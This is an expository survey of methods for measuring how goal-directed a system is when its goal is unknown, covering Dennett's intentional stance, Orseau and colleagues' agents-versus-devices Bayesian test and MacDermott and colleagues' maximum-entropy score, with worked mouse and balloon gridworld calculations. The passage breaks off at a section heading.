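# Measuring how goal-directed a system is when its goal is unknown

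## Degree of goal-directedness and the identity of the goal

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of some end. People often attribute it to one another, to animals and to some machines, and many philosophers regard the capacity to act for goals as the core of agency. Over the past decade, a small number of researchers, many of them concerned with AI safety, have tried to quantify goal-directedness. Some of their measures do not require the observer to know the goal beforehand. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that recommends content. Someone may suspect that the program is trying to influence its users' preferences but have no clear idea in which direction.

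How strongly a system pursues a goal is a separate matter from which goal it pursues. A mouse in a walled pen, with cheese and water side by side in one corner, might take the shortest way to that corner wherever it is put down. It is clearly pursuing something, but an observer couldn't tell whether it wants the cheese or the water. A second mouse, in the same pen with the water removed, might drift about and turn towards the cheese only a little more often than away from it. If this mouse has a goal, it is probably the cheese, but it pursues the cheese only weakly.

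The problem of identifying a system's goal has its own technical literature, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward and a program learns behaviour that earns a lot of it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the inverse problem as recovering the reward from behaviour that the researcher assumes is already optimal. Because optimality is assumed, solving this problem does not measure how goal-directed the system is. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that inferring a goal does not settle whether the system is an agent. MacDermott and colleagues likewise distinguish the question they study, to what extent a system is optimising a goal, from the question of which goal it is optimising.

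When the goal is known, the observer can compare behaviour directly with the best way of reaching it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) did this for a language model moving through grids towards a goal, comparing how often the model took each action with the optimal frequencies. The match was worse on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles. This could reflect either weaker pursuit of the goal or a harder task. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measure should distinguish being directed at a goal from being able to reach it.

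### A mouse on nine squares

The pen is a three-by-three grid of squares with the cheese in the top right corner. At each step the mouse moves up, down, left or right, and if it pushes against the outer wall it stays where it is. The square it stands on is the *state*. Its next square depends only on its current square and its move, not on how it got there, which makes the pen a *Markov decision process*. Grids like this, called *gridworlds*, are the usual test bed for the measures because a computer can work out the optimal behaviour exactly.

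A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Under one policy, the mouse moves right until it meets the wall and then always moves up. Under another, it picks each of the four moves with probability 1/4 on every square. The pen has nine squares with four possible moves on each, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 policies without randomness.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the goal favours. It is called a *reward function* when it assigns these numbers step by step. The goal "be where the cheese is" becomes a function with the value 1 on the top right square and 0 on the other eight. A policy is judged by its expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less, and a policy with the highest total is optimal. More than one policy may be optimal. For example, going right and then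 up is as quick as going up and then right.

To measure goal-directedness without knowing the goal, an observer must specify a *candidate family*, the set of utility functions that count as possible goals. For the pen, it might contain nine functions, each assigning 1 to a single square and 0 to the others, or every possible assignment of numbers to the squares. It might even contain functions of the mouse's whole history, including every square visited and every move made.

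Behaviour rarely narrows such a family to one member. Ng and Russell call this difficulty *degeneracy*, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. A function that gives 0 on every square makes all policies optimal, since they all score the same. Doubling every value leaves the same policies optimal. In a less trivial case, a mouse that heads straight for the top right corner is optimal for the cheese function and also for one that gives 1 on that corner and 1/2 on the two squares next to it. More data of the same kind will not help, because the reward function stays undetermined even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress. A goal can also always be made more specific. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone would tell a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win it by a certain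 margin.

### The intentional stance

Most of this work starts from the *intentional stance*, a way of predicting a system's behaviour that the philosopher Daniel Dennett named in *Intentional Systems* (1971). The best chess programs of the time were already too complicated for an opponent to predict by tracing the machine's electrical state, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or by following its program, which he calls the design stance. An opponent taking the intentional stance could still work out the best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the machine to make it. We unconsciously take the same stance towards animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about its nervous system.

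In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how an observer can predict an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what beliefs, and then what desires, the object ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. If this procedure reliably predicts a large amount of the object's behaviour, Dennett counts the object as a believer in the full sense, whatever is going on inside it.

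Dennett's strategy of predicting a system's behavior by assuming it is rational can succeed to different degrees. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that estimate wherever the system's performance shows flaws. The strategy can be useful even when it doesn't single out one action. In a typical chess position, it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. Dennett's examples range from people, through clams and thermostats, down to lightning, which an electrician once described to him as wanting the best path to ground. He says the strategy works "at least a little bit" even in the worst of these cases.

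*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) measures a pattern by how much it shortens a description of the data. Its example is a picture of 900 dots arranged in alternating black and white bars, with some dots flipped at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots" takes far fewer when there are few exceptions, but the saving shrinks to nothing as the noise increases. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the verbatim one, even if nobody has thought of that description. A goal can likewise be a short description of most of what a system does, with the system's mistakes as the exceptions.

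One objection is that goal-directedness, measured this way, depends on the observer. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics and would have no use for beliefs and desires. Dennett replies that Martians who followed only the particles would miss what physically different actions have in common. A stockbroker, for example, can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements, all with the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. Rajcic and Søgaard reject this objective reading for the formal measures, and hold that a score shows only the fit between a formal model and the system it models. Their objection is strongest against the choices of which goals to admit and what to compare the predictions with, because once those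 are made, the predictive success can be calculated.

### Likelihood, entropy and the nat

The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to what happened. Suppose ten tosses of a coin give eight heads and two tails, in some particular order. For a fair coin, the probability of that exact sequence is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.00098. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, it is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. The biased coin explains the tosses better, since its likelihood is nearly seven times that of the fair coin.

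Long records have very small probabilities, so it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. The log-likelihoods of the ten tosses are −6.93 for the fair coin and −5.00 for the biased one. The difference is 1.93 nats, or 0.19 nats per toss. A difference of *d* nats means that the data are *e*ᵈ times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

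*Entropy* is the average negative log-probability of the outcome. It measures how unpredictable the coin is to someone who knows its bias. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats per toss, the coin that favours heads four to one has 0.50, and a coin with two heads has zero. The 0.19 nats are therefore how much less unpredictable the four-to-one coin is than a fair coin to someone who knows its bias.

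MacDermott and colleagues give an example with the same numbers, in which a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to the left or the right, equally often, and goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The hypothesis that the mouse is pursuing the cheese, adjusted for its error rate, predicts its decisions better than a random guess by 0.19 nats per decision. For a mouse that never errs, the improvement is 0.69 nats. The two mice have the same goal and differ only in how goal-directed they are.

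The adjustment for error is needed because overconfident predictions score badly. Someone who believed that the biased coin lands heads 99 times in 100 would average −0.93 per toss, worse than someone who thought it fair. Someone certain of heads would score minus infinity at the first tail, because they gave it probability zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A hypothesis that a mouse always takes the best move would fail in the same way at the mouse's first mistake. The measures therefore model agents as imperfect. Some assume a fixed chance of a wrong move. Others use a *soft-optimal policy*, which makes better actions more likely, and a *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly it favours them.

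### Every behaviour is optimal for some utility function

It is tempting to think that a system has a goal if its behaviour is optimal for some utility function. The test excludes nothing. Take any system that follows a fixed rule. Write *h* for everything that has happened so far and π(*h*) for the action the system takes next, and define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*h*), and 0 otherwise.

U gives the system 1 for each action it takes, so over *n* steps the system collects *n*, the maximum possible. Anything that behaves differently collects less, so the system is the only optimal one for U. If it acts partly at random, U can be set to 1 for every action it has some chance of taking. The system is then still optimal, but so are others. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, whose utility function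 returns 1 as long as it does whatever it in fact does. Xu and Rivera (2024) likewise note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour once it applies to histories of actions.

Dennett had already described this problem using a lectern. If we say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. But if this makes the lectern an intentional system, he writes, "anything at all is." His answer is that the prediction gains us nothing, because we already knew the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. U has the same fault, since nobody can write it down without first knowing the whole policy. A procedure that searches a candidate family for the best fit cannot detect this fault. If the family includes U,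 the procedure will find it and report a perfect score.

The size of the error is easy to work out in the pen of nine squares. If a mouse keeps circling the outer eight clockwise, the made-to-measure function predicts each move with certainty, where chance would give it a probability of 1/4. That is a gain of 1.39 nats a step, or 11.1 nats a lap. If the family contains only functions of the square the mouse is on, circling is optimal only when all eight outer squares are worth the same, because otherwise the mouse would do better to stay on a more valuable square by pushing against the wall. But if they are all worth the same, turning back or standing still is just as good as circling. At the four corners, every move keeps the mouse on the outer squares, so the hypothesis of equal value predicts no better than chance. At the other four, it rules out only the step into the centre and gives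 the clockwise move a probability of 1/3. The gain is 1.15 nats a lap, about a tenth of the made-to-measure function's.

A meaningful measure has to prevent such functions from scoring best, and researchers have found four ways to do this. The first is to restrict the family of candidate functions. MacDermott and colleagues do this by defining utility functions only over chosen features of the world, the *target variables*, which can leave out the system's own actions. The second is to penalise complicated candidates, for instance by their *description length*, the length of the shortest program that produces them, so that a function that merely copies out a long policy is penalised for its length. The third, used by Orseau and colleagues, is to compare the goal with a rival explanation in which the system is a *device*, described directly by its input-output rule, with no goal. The fourth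 is to intervene on the environment and see whether the system would act differently if its actions had different consequences, a test that Xu and Rivera trace to the causal account of agency by Kenton and colleagues. For example, if the cheese is moved, a mouse that wants it will change its route, but the twitching creature will behave as before.

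## Agents versus devices: a probability that a system has some goal

In 2018, Orseau and colleagues developed a method that takes a record of what a system did and returns the probability that the system is an agent pursuing some goal rather than a device.

They introduce the idea with cases borrowed from Dennett. A falling stone follows a parabola. Someone who holds that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it takes that particular curve, so Newton's laws explain the fall better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. They also consider AlphaGo's policy network, the part of DeepMind's Go-playing program that takes a board position and returns a move without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device means listing a great many weights that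 look arbitrary, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short, so a purely reactive system can count as an agent.

### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

The observer watches a system that receives an input and returns an output at each time step. A device, in the formal sense, is any rule that gives a probability to each possible next output, given the inputs and outputs so far. The observer picks a class of devices, gives each device *d* a weight *w* (the weights add up to 1), and averages the probabilities that the devices assign to the observed outputs:

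M(device) = Σ *w*(*d*) × P(outputs | inputs, *d*).

Statisticians call such an average a *mixture*. The observer builds another one from the candidate family of utility functions *u*, using a model of how a system with each goal would behave:

M(agent) = Σ *w*(*u*) × P(outputs | inputs, *u*).

Before looking at the record, the observer gives "agent" and "device" a probability of 1/2 each. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "agent" after seeing the record, known as its *posterior*, is

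P(agent | record) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)).

With equal priors, if the record is three times as probable under the goals as under the devices, the posterior probability that the system has a goal is 3/4. The difference between the two log-likelihoods, in nats, is the natural logarithm of the posterior odds.

The same sums also give a probability for each particular goal. Given that the system is an agent, the posterior probability of a goal is that goal's share of M(agent). When M(agent) is far larger than M(device) but several goals contribute equally to it, the observer can be almost sure that the system has one of these goals without knowing which.

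### Goal pursuit with an unknown error rate

To calculate M(agent), the observer needs to know how likely each action is under each candidate goal. For every goal, Orseau and colleagues work out the best actions at each step. They assume that the agent chooses uniformly among the best actions with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise chooses uniformly among the remaining actions. This differs slightly from the standard ε-greedy policy in reinforcement learning, in which a random choice can also land on a best action. They ruled that out so that they could average over ε exactly.

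Since nobody knows ε in advance, they treat all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose there are *T* steps with *A* possible actions at each, that *b* of these are best at a given step (*b* can vary from step to step), and that the system takes a best action *k* times. The average comes to

P(outputs | inputs, *u*) = 1/(*T* + 1) × 1/C(*T*, *k*) × (1/*b* for each best choice) × (1/(*A* − *b*) for each other choice),

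where C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* steps out of *T*.

Suppose a mouse makes ten moves, choosing each time from four possible moves of which one is best, and nine of its moves are best. With the error rate ε unknown, all eleven possible counts of best moves, from none to ten, are equally probable, which gives a factor of 1/11. The single mistake could have come at any of the ten steps, which gives 1/10, and could have been any of three wrong moves, which gives 1/3. The probability of the record under this goal is therefore 1/330, a negative log probability of 5.80 nats. For a mouse that moves at random, the probability is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million, which is 13.86 nats. The goal therefore improves on chance by 8.06 nats, or 0.81 per step. An observer who knew beforehand that ε was 0.1 would have assigned the record a probability of about 1/77, so not knowing the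 error rate adds 1.45 nats.

This model of error is crude because it makes all wrong moves equally probable. It treats a near miss and a blunder alike, whereas a weak chess player's mistakes are far from uniformly random. Oddly, letting ε run all the way to 1 also means that a system that steadily avoids the cheese can look like a very poor pursuer of it. If the mouse avoided the best move on all ten steps, the formula would give 1/11 × (1/3)¹⁰, about 1 in 650,000, which is still better than chance. A goal that the system cannot affect, however, scores worse than chance. All four moves are then equally good at every step, and the formula gives one eleventh of the chance probability.

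### The cost of not knowing the goal

Suppose the family has *N* goals, each with weight 1/*N*, and let *u*\* be the one that fits best. M(agent) is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as the term for *u*\*:

M(agent) ≥ (1/*N*) × P(outputs | inputs, *u*\*).

The mixture's log loss exceeds that of the best goal by at most ln *N* nats, which is 1.39 nats for four goals. In the ten-step example, the mixture assigns the record a probability of at least 1/1,320, which is still 6.68 nats better than chance.

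The bound applies once to the whole record, so it matters less the longer the observer watches. It grows slowly with the number of goals in the family, from 6.9 nats for a thousand goals to 13.8 for a million. For a short record it can still change the conclusion, since a family of a million goals could cancel the mouse's entire advantage of 8.06 nats.

The penalty is the full ln *N* only when one goal fits and the others contribute almost nothing. If *m* of the *N* goals fit equally well, the penalty is about ln(*N*/*m*). If the only two goals in the family are cheese and water, and both are on the same square, they predict the same moves and the penalty is zero. The penalty comes from giving weight to goals that turned out not to fit, not from being unable to choose between goals that fit. A measure that takes the best goal instead of the average avoids it.

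### Tests with four balloons

The experiments use a walled gridworld containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The system is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right, and the experimenters steered it along paths they chose. The candidate family contains four goals, one per balloon, and each gives a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 otherwise.

The devices know only two things: what is on the square in front of them (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of the four colours) and which way they last moved. That makes 24 contexts and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, rules without randomness. Orseau and colleagues average over all ways of assigning probabilities to the four moves in each context. If the triangle has been in a context *n* times and made the four moves *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and *n*₄ times, that context contributes a factor of

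6 × *n*₁! *n*₂! *n*₃! *n*₄! / (*n* + 3)!

to M(device). Imagine a triangle that circles round four open squares. It meets just four contexts and always makes the same move in each. Six visits to one context have a probability of 1/84, compared with 1/4,096 by chance, so 24 steps cost 4 × ln 84 = 17.7 nats, where chance would cost 33.3. Nobody needs to write down the rule for circling beforehand, because the mixture picks it up within a few laps.

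The table gives the published scores in nats (lower is better) for the five paths on which the triangle kept to one pattern. The last two columns show the negative logarithm of the losing explanation's posterior, first as calculated from the two scores and then as Orseau and colleagues printed it.

| Path | Device | Agent | Implied | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 19.47 | 19.40 |
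| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 6.85 | 6.85 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 11.49 | 11.49 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 25.46 | 17.24 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 2.55 | 2.55 |

At least one of the three printed numbers in the wall-following row must be wrong. The costs imply a probability of about 1 in 114 billion that the system is an agent, while the printed posterior corresponds to about 1 in 31 million. With either figure, the system is far more likely to be a device. The circling row is off by 0.07, which is too small to matter.

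The posterior favors an agent for both paths to a balloon and a device for circling and wall-following, as it should. But it measures how strong the evidence is that a system has one of the goals, not how strongly the system pursues it. The odds of being an agent are about 940 to 1 for the triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon, and nearly 100,000 to 1 for the one that takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would do. The slower triangle's odds are higher because its path is longer and harder to reproduce with a simple reactive rule.

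Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but that it stops looking like an agent once a simple rule ("when there is a wall in front, turn right") explains its behavior. Their test does not compare those two explanations, because avoiding walls is not one of the four goals. The agent cost of 45.55 shows only that the triangle was not heading for a balloon.

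On the random path, both explanations do worse than pure chance, which has a negative log-likelihood of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats. The posterior for "device" is still 0.92, because the method assumes that every system is either an agent or a device. If "moves at random" had been a third hypothesis with the same prior, its posterior would have been about 0.95. A high posterior for one hypothesis may therefore just mean that the other did even worse, so it is safer to read it alongside both negative log-likelihoods.

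### Changing goals midway

People often change goals partway through a task, as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum noted in their work on how observers infer intentions. Orseau and colleagues allow for this with a second version of the agent mixture. At step *t*, the agent has a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) of dropping its current goal and drawing again from the four. The probability that it never does so in *t* steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × *t*/(*t* + 1), which equals 1/(*t* + 1). For a system that keeps to one goal, allowing switches therefore lowers the log-probability that the mixture assigns to its actions by at most ln(*t* + 1), or 4.1 nats over 60 steps. The closed formula for averaging over ε does not combine well with switching, so they use 50 evenly spaced values of ε.

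They tested this version on a path in which the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. (They call the first balloon magenta in one place and blue in another, but the probabilities they describe fit blue.) The path's negative log probability is 64.49 nats under the device mixture and 30.30 under the switching agent, so the odds favour an agent by about 700 trillion to 1. For an agent that must keep the same goal throughout, the figure is 92.14. If they had allowed only such agents, the odds would have favoured a device by about a trillion to 1.

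The triangle's target was uncertain for much of the journey. Between steps 3 and 19, the magenta balloon seemed not to be the target, and this became clearer from step 10, when the triangle entered a corridor, but the red, green and blue balloons all remained possible. After the triangle turned away from the blue balloon, the target was again in doubt, and green became the likely target only once the triangle had passed the entrance to the middle corridor. Even so, the posterior for "agent" given the whole path rounds to 1.0000.

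Doubt about the goal has little effect because goals that call for the same moves all contribute to predicting them. When three goals out of four agree, not knowing which is the true one lowers the log-probability of the moves by ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats. But Orseau and colleagues report the probability of "agent" only for the complete path, by the end of which the target was clear, and not for earlier points such as step 15, when three balloons were still possible targets. Their example shows that a record can be firmly classed as an agent's despite long stretches of doubt about the goal, and the ln *N* bound gives a reason to expect the same when the goal is still in doubt at the end of the record.

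A penalty on each switch of goal prevents the method from making any wandering look purposeful. A switch at step 20 carries a penalty of about ln 21 + ln 4 = 4.4 nats, and a perfectly predicted move gains at most 1.39 nats over chance, so a switch produces a net gain only if the new goal predicts at least four moves. Systems that change direction more often than that will not look like agents.

### What the observer brings

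Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative, and the posterior a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. These enter partly through the prior. If an observer began by thinking devices a thousand times as likely as agents, the slow route would still convince them, but the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon would leave them undecided, because the evidence in that case is only 940 to 1 in favor of an agent.

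The choice of devices can matter much more, as a calculation with the two formulas shows. In the earlier example, the pen has nine squares with cheese in the top right corner, and the mouse moves right until it meets the wall and then up. This mouse never makes a mistake. If we put it down 100 times on each square and record one move each time, we get 900 moves. The candidate goals are the nine squares. On five of the squares two moves are equally good, so the hypothesis that the mouse's goal is the cheese gives its actual move a probability of only 1/2. The agent mixture's total log loss on the 900 moves is 356 nats, nearly all of it from those ties.

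Suppose first that the devices do not receive the mouse's square as input. They can then learn only that the mouse moves right two thirds of the time and up the rest, which gives a loss of 588 nats, and "agent" wins by 232 nats. Now suppose the devices do receive the square. Each square on which the mouse made the same move 100 times adds 12.1 nats, so all nine add up to 109, and "device" wins by 247. The mouse pursues the cheese perfectly in both cases. But the goal does not explain the mouse's habit of going right before going up, so given enough data, a device that can learn this habit will predict the moves better than the goal does.

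Rajcic and Søgaard contend that anyone who probes for intentional behaviour will find it. This objection is weaker here than it would be for a measure with no rival hypothesis, because the comparison can favour the device, as it did for circling. Orseau and colleagues largely accept Rajcic and Søgaard's wider claim that a score depends on the observer's framework, and suggest that the prior over devices could depend on how much computing power the observer has. They also describe a version that admits every computable device and reward function, weighted by description length, but their experiments use hand-picked devices and goals. Those experiments, with four balloons and 24 contexts, show that the method works as intended on a toy problem, but they don't show how to choose the devices and goals for an animal or a large program.

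### Criticism and later work

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections. One is that the method cannot tell agents from devices in very small settings, such as a system that makes a single yes-or-no decision, because no description can be shorter than the behaviour itself. The formulas support this objection. When there are two possible outputs, one of them best, and the devices have a single context, a system that gives the same output *T* times has a probability of 1/(*T* + 1) under both explanations, so the posterior stays at 1/2 however long the observer watches.

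Kenton and colleagues also object that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They think the 2018 definition may wrongly class such a rock as an agent. The rock is a weak example, because "it stays where it is" is an excellent description of it as a device. The objection is stronger for a system whose accidentally optimal behaviour is complicated, because describing that system by its goal would be shorter than describing it as a device.

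*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also argues that behaviour is not enough. Outside circumstances can hide a system's abilities, as when the best poker player at the table loses through bad luck, and systems that behave alike can differ greatly inside. Orseau and colleagues could reply to the first objection that their method need not count bad luck against a player, because it scores each choice by its expected reward rather than its outcome. They have no such reply to the second, because their method ignores inner mechanisms by design.

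*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024), which shares an author with the 2018 work, proves that made-to-measure goals remain a problem when the observer also attributes beliefs to the system. Every deterministic behaviour has a trivial explanation in which the system believes it will lose all hope of success unless it does exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues present the result as a challenge for the 2018 approach. The balloon tests avoid the problem because the family has only four goals and the agent's beliefs about the map are correct. With a wider family, telling agents from devices would depend entirely on the weights.

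Other researchers have built on the proposal without repeating its tests. MacDermott and colleagues regard it as the earlier work closest to their own. They replace the fixed chance of error with a different model of imperfect behaviour and expect their algorithms to be easier to scale up with neural networks. Xu and Rivera point out that Orseau and colleagues tried the method only in small gridworlds. Their measure replaces the device mixture with a policy drawn at random, though they find the mixture more elegant.

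The 2018 method also assumes that someone has already marked out the system and separated its inputs from its outputs. Gunnar Zarncke, in *unsupervised agent discovery*, tries to automate this step, starting from unlabelled recordings of many variables. His program groups variables that carry information about one another. It then checks whether each group has a boundary, a set of input and output variables through which nearly all influence between inside and outside passes. In simulations with simple controllers, the program tended to merge agents that shared resources. It also treated separate systems that did exactly the same thing, such as solar panels responding to the same sunlight, as a single agent. Zarncke suggests inferring the groups' goals afterwards by inverse reinforcement learning, but has not yet implemented this.

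In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) try to find an agent and reconstruct its policy at the same time. Instead of a list of goals, they use a neural network already trained to pursue one goal, collecting food in a 15-by-15 gridworld. They trained a second network to reach the lower left edge. A third system started from the food-collector's weights, with a penalty for moving away from them. Its only input was pictures of the grid, which showed the edge-seeker and a decoy moving at random, with no record of their actions. It had to predict each picture on the assumption that an agent was choosing what happened next.

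After 35 episodes, this third system played the edge-seeking game, on average over five runs, far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the network it had watched. Kuhn and colleagues infer that it had distinguished the agent from the decoy. This evidence is indirect, because the system never outputs a probability that something is an agent. They had also chosen a starting network with the same structure as the one it was to imitate. A random walk is also the easiest decoy to reject. A decoy that circled or followed walls would be a harder test, because its moves would be predictable without leading to a goal.

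## The maximum-entropy score: how well the best candidate goal predicts behaviour

The agents-versus-devices test gave a slow route to a balloon higher odds of agency than a direct one, because the longer path supplied more evidence. MacDermott and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) instead measure how goal-directed a system is. Their *maximum-entropy score* is how much better a goal predicts the system's choices than random guessing does, measured in nats rather than as a probability. The score uses the candidate goal that predicts best, whereas Orseau and colleagues average over the candidate goals, and it doesn't consider the rival hypothesis that the system is a device.

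### The mouse as a causal network

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of its *parents*, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the rules together gives the probability of any combination of values. The network is *causal* if the arrows stand for direct causes. An observer can then work out what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a certain value, by deleting that variable's rule and keeping the others.

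The running example of MacDermott and colleagues has three variables. S is the side the cheese is on, left or right with equal probability. D is the direction the mouse moves, and T is whether it gets the cheese. An arrow runs from S to D because the mouse can tell where the cheese is, and both S and D have arrows to T. The mouse's policy is its rule for choosing D, for example "move towards the cheese with probability 0.8".

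To add a goal to the network, the observer supposes that D is a decision and attaches a utility to T, say +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The result is a *causal influence diagram*. It does not specify the rule for choosing D, so the observer can compare the mouse's actual policy with the policies that a mouse with this goal might follow.

Kenton and colleagues earlier proposed a method for discovering agents in causal models. It needs extra variables for the mechanisms behind the ordinary ones, such as how the mouse chooses. MacDermott and colleagues object that a model of the same mouse can include or omit these variables, and that the earlier method finds an agent only when they are included. It also assumes that the agent's utility is already a variable in the model. In the newer measure, the observer adds utility to an ordinary network as a hypothesis about the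 system's mental state, then tests it.

### The most random policy at each level of success

To test the hypothesis, the observer has to know what a mouse that wants the cheese would do, including the mistakes it would make. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success a mouse could have, so that imperfect agents can also count as goal-directed. With utilities of +1 and −1, the mouse's expected utility can be anywhere from −1, if it never gets the cheese, to 1, if it always does. At each level, they take the most random policy, meaning the one with the highest entropy.

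Many policies have an expected utility of 0.6. One goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 on either side. Another always goes to the cheese when it is on the left, but with probability only 0.6 when it is on the right. The first policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats and the second 0.34. The second is more predictable because it is biased towards the left, and wanting cheese gives no reason to expect that bias. The first is therefore what the hypothesis predicts for a mouse at this level of competence.

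This choice follows the *principle of maximum entropy*, which is to pick the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies a known constraint, so as to add as few further assumptions as possible. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions a second justification, which treats prediction as a game. If an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those that satisfy the constraint, predicting the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected log loss.

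The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

score(π, U) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(D | parents of D) − ln(1/|D|) ) ].

Here π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for U at all attainable levels of success, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and |D| is the number of options at a decision. E is the average over what happens when the system follows its actual policy π. The first logarithm measures how well π′ predicts the system's choice, and the second measures how well a random guess would.

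### A mouse that errs one time in five

When there is a single decision, the maximum-entropy policies are exactly the soft-optimal ones. The probability of each move is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β is the rationality parameter. The mouse then goes to the cheese with probability

*e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β).

At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows its moves get closer to perfect. At β = ln 2 the formula gives 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8.

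Suppose the real mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, which gives it an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The policy with β = ln 2 matches the mouse's behaviour exactly, so no other β predicts it better. The average log-probability of the mouse's move is −0.50 under this policy, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19 nats, the same as in the two-coin comparison. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite and the score is 0.69 nats.

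The mouse with the bias towards the left also scores 0.19, because it too reaches the cheese 80% of the time and the best prediction of it from the cheese alone is again 0.8. Gleave and Toyer derive a formula showing that, in Markov decision processes, the fit of a soft-optimal model depends on the observed behaviour only through its expected total reward. Two policies that do equally well on a goal therefore have the same score for that goal, however different their habits. Always going right before going up could cause a perfect mouse to be classified as a device in the agents-versus-devices test, but it does not affect this score.

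The score also reflects how unlikely the same performance would be by luck. By the Chernoff bound, a mouse that moves at random has a chance of at most *e*^(−0.193*n*) of reaching the cheese in 80% or more of *n* trials. For 100 trials, this bound is about one in 230 million.

An observer often has only a record of runs, not the policy itself. MacDermott and colleagues then replace the expectation with an average over the record, which they call an unbiased estimate. It is unbiased for a predictor chosen beforehand, but fitting β to the same record pushes the estimate up. For example, a mouse that moves at random has a true score of zero, but in ten runs it will usually go to the cheese more or fewer than five times, and some value of β will fit the difference. Its estimated score will average 0.05 nats, about a quarter of the score of the mouse that is right four times in five. The bias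 shrinks as the record grows.

### One constraint instead of many

The measure adapts Brian Ziebart's *maximum causal entropy* method, a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Gleave and Toyer say it models a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so that departures from the best action can be treated as random mistakes. The method starts with a list of features, such as the time spent on each square, and looks for the most random policy that matches the demonstrator's average for each feature. The formula for this policy contains a weight for each feature, and researchers read the weights as a reward function. The original method can therefore return only a reward function that is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

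MacDermott and colleagues impose a single constraint, on expected utility, so U can be any function. Others have instead put U straight into Ziebart's formula, which amounts to fixing β at 1 and makes the result depend on the units of utility. For the perfect mouse, the average log-probability is then −0.13 when the utilities are ±1 and −0.018 when they are ±2, although the goal is the same. For the mouse that errs one time in five, doubling the utilities changes the prediction from 0.17 nats better than chance to 0.13 nats worse. If β is free, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the predictions unchanged.

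### Several decisions in a row

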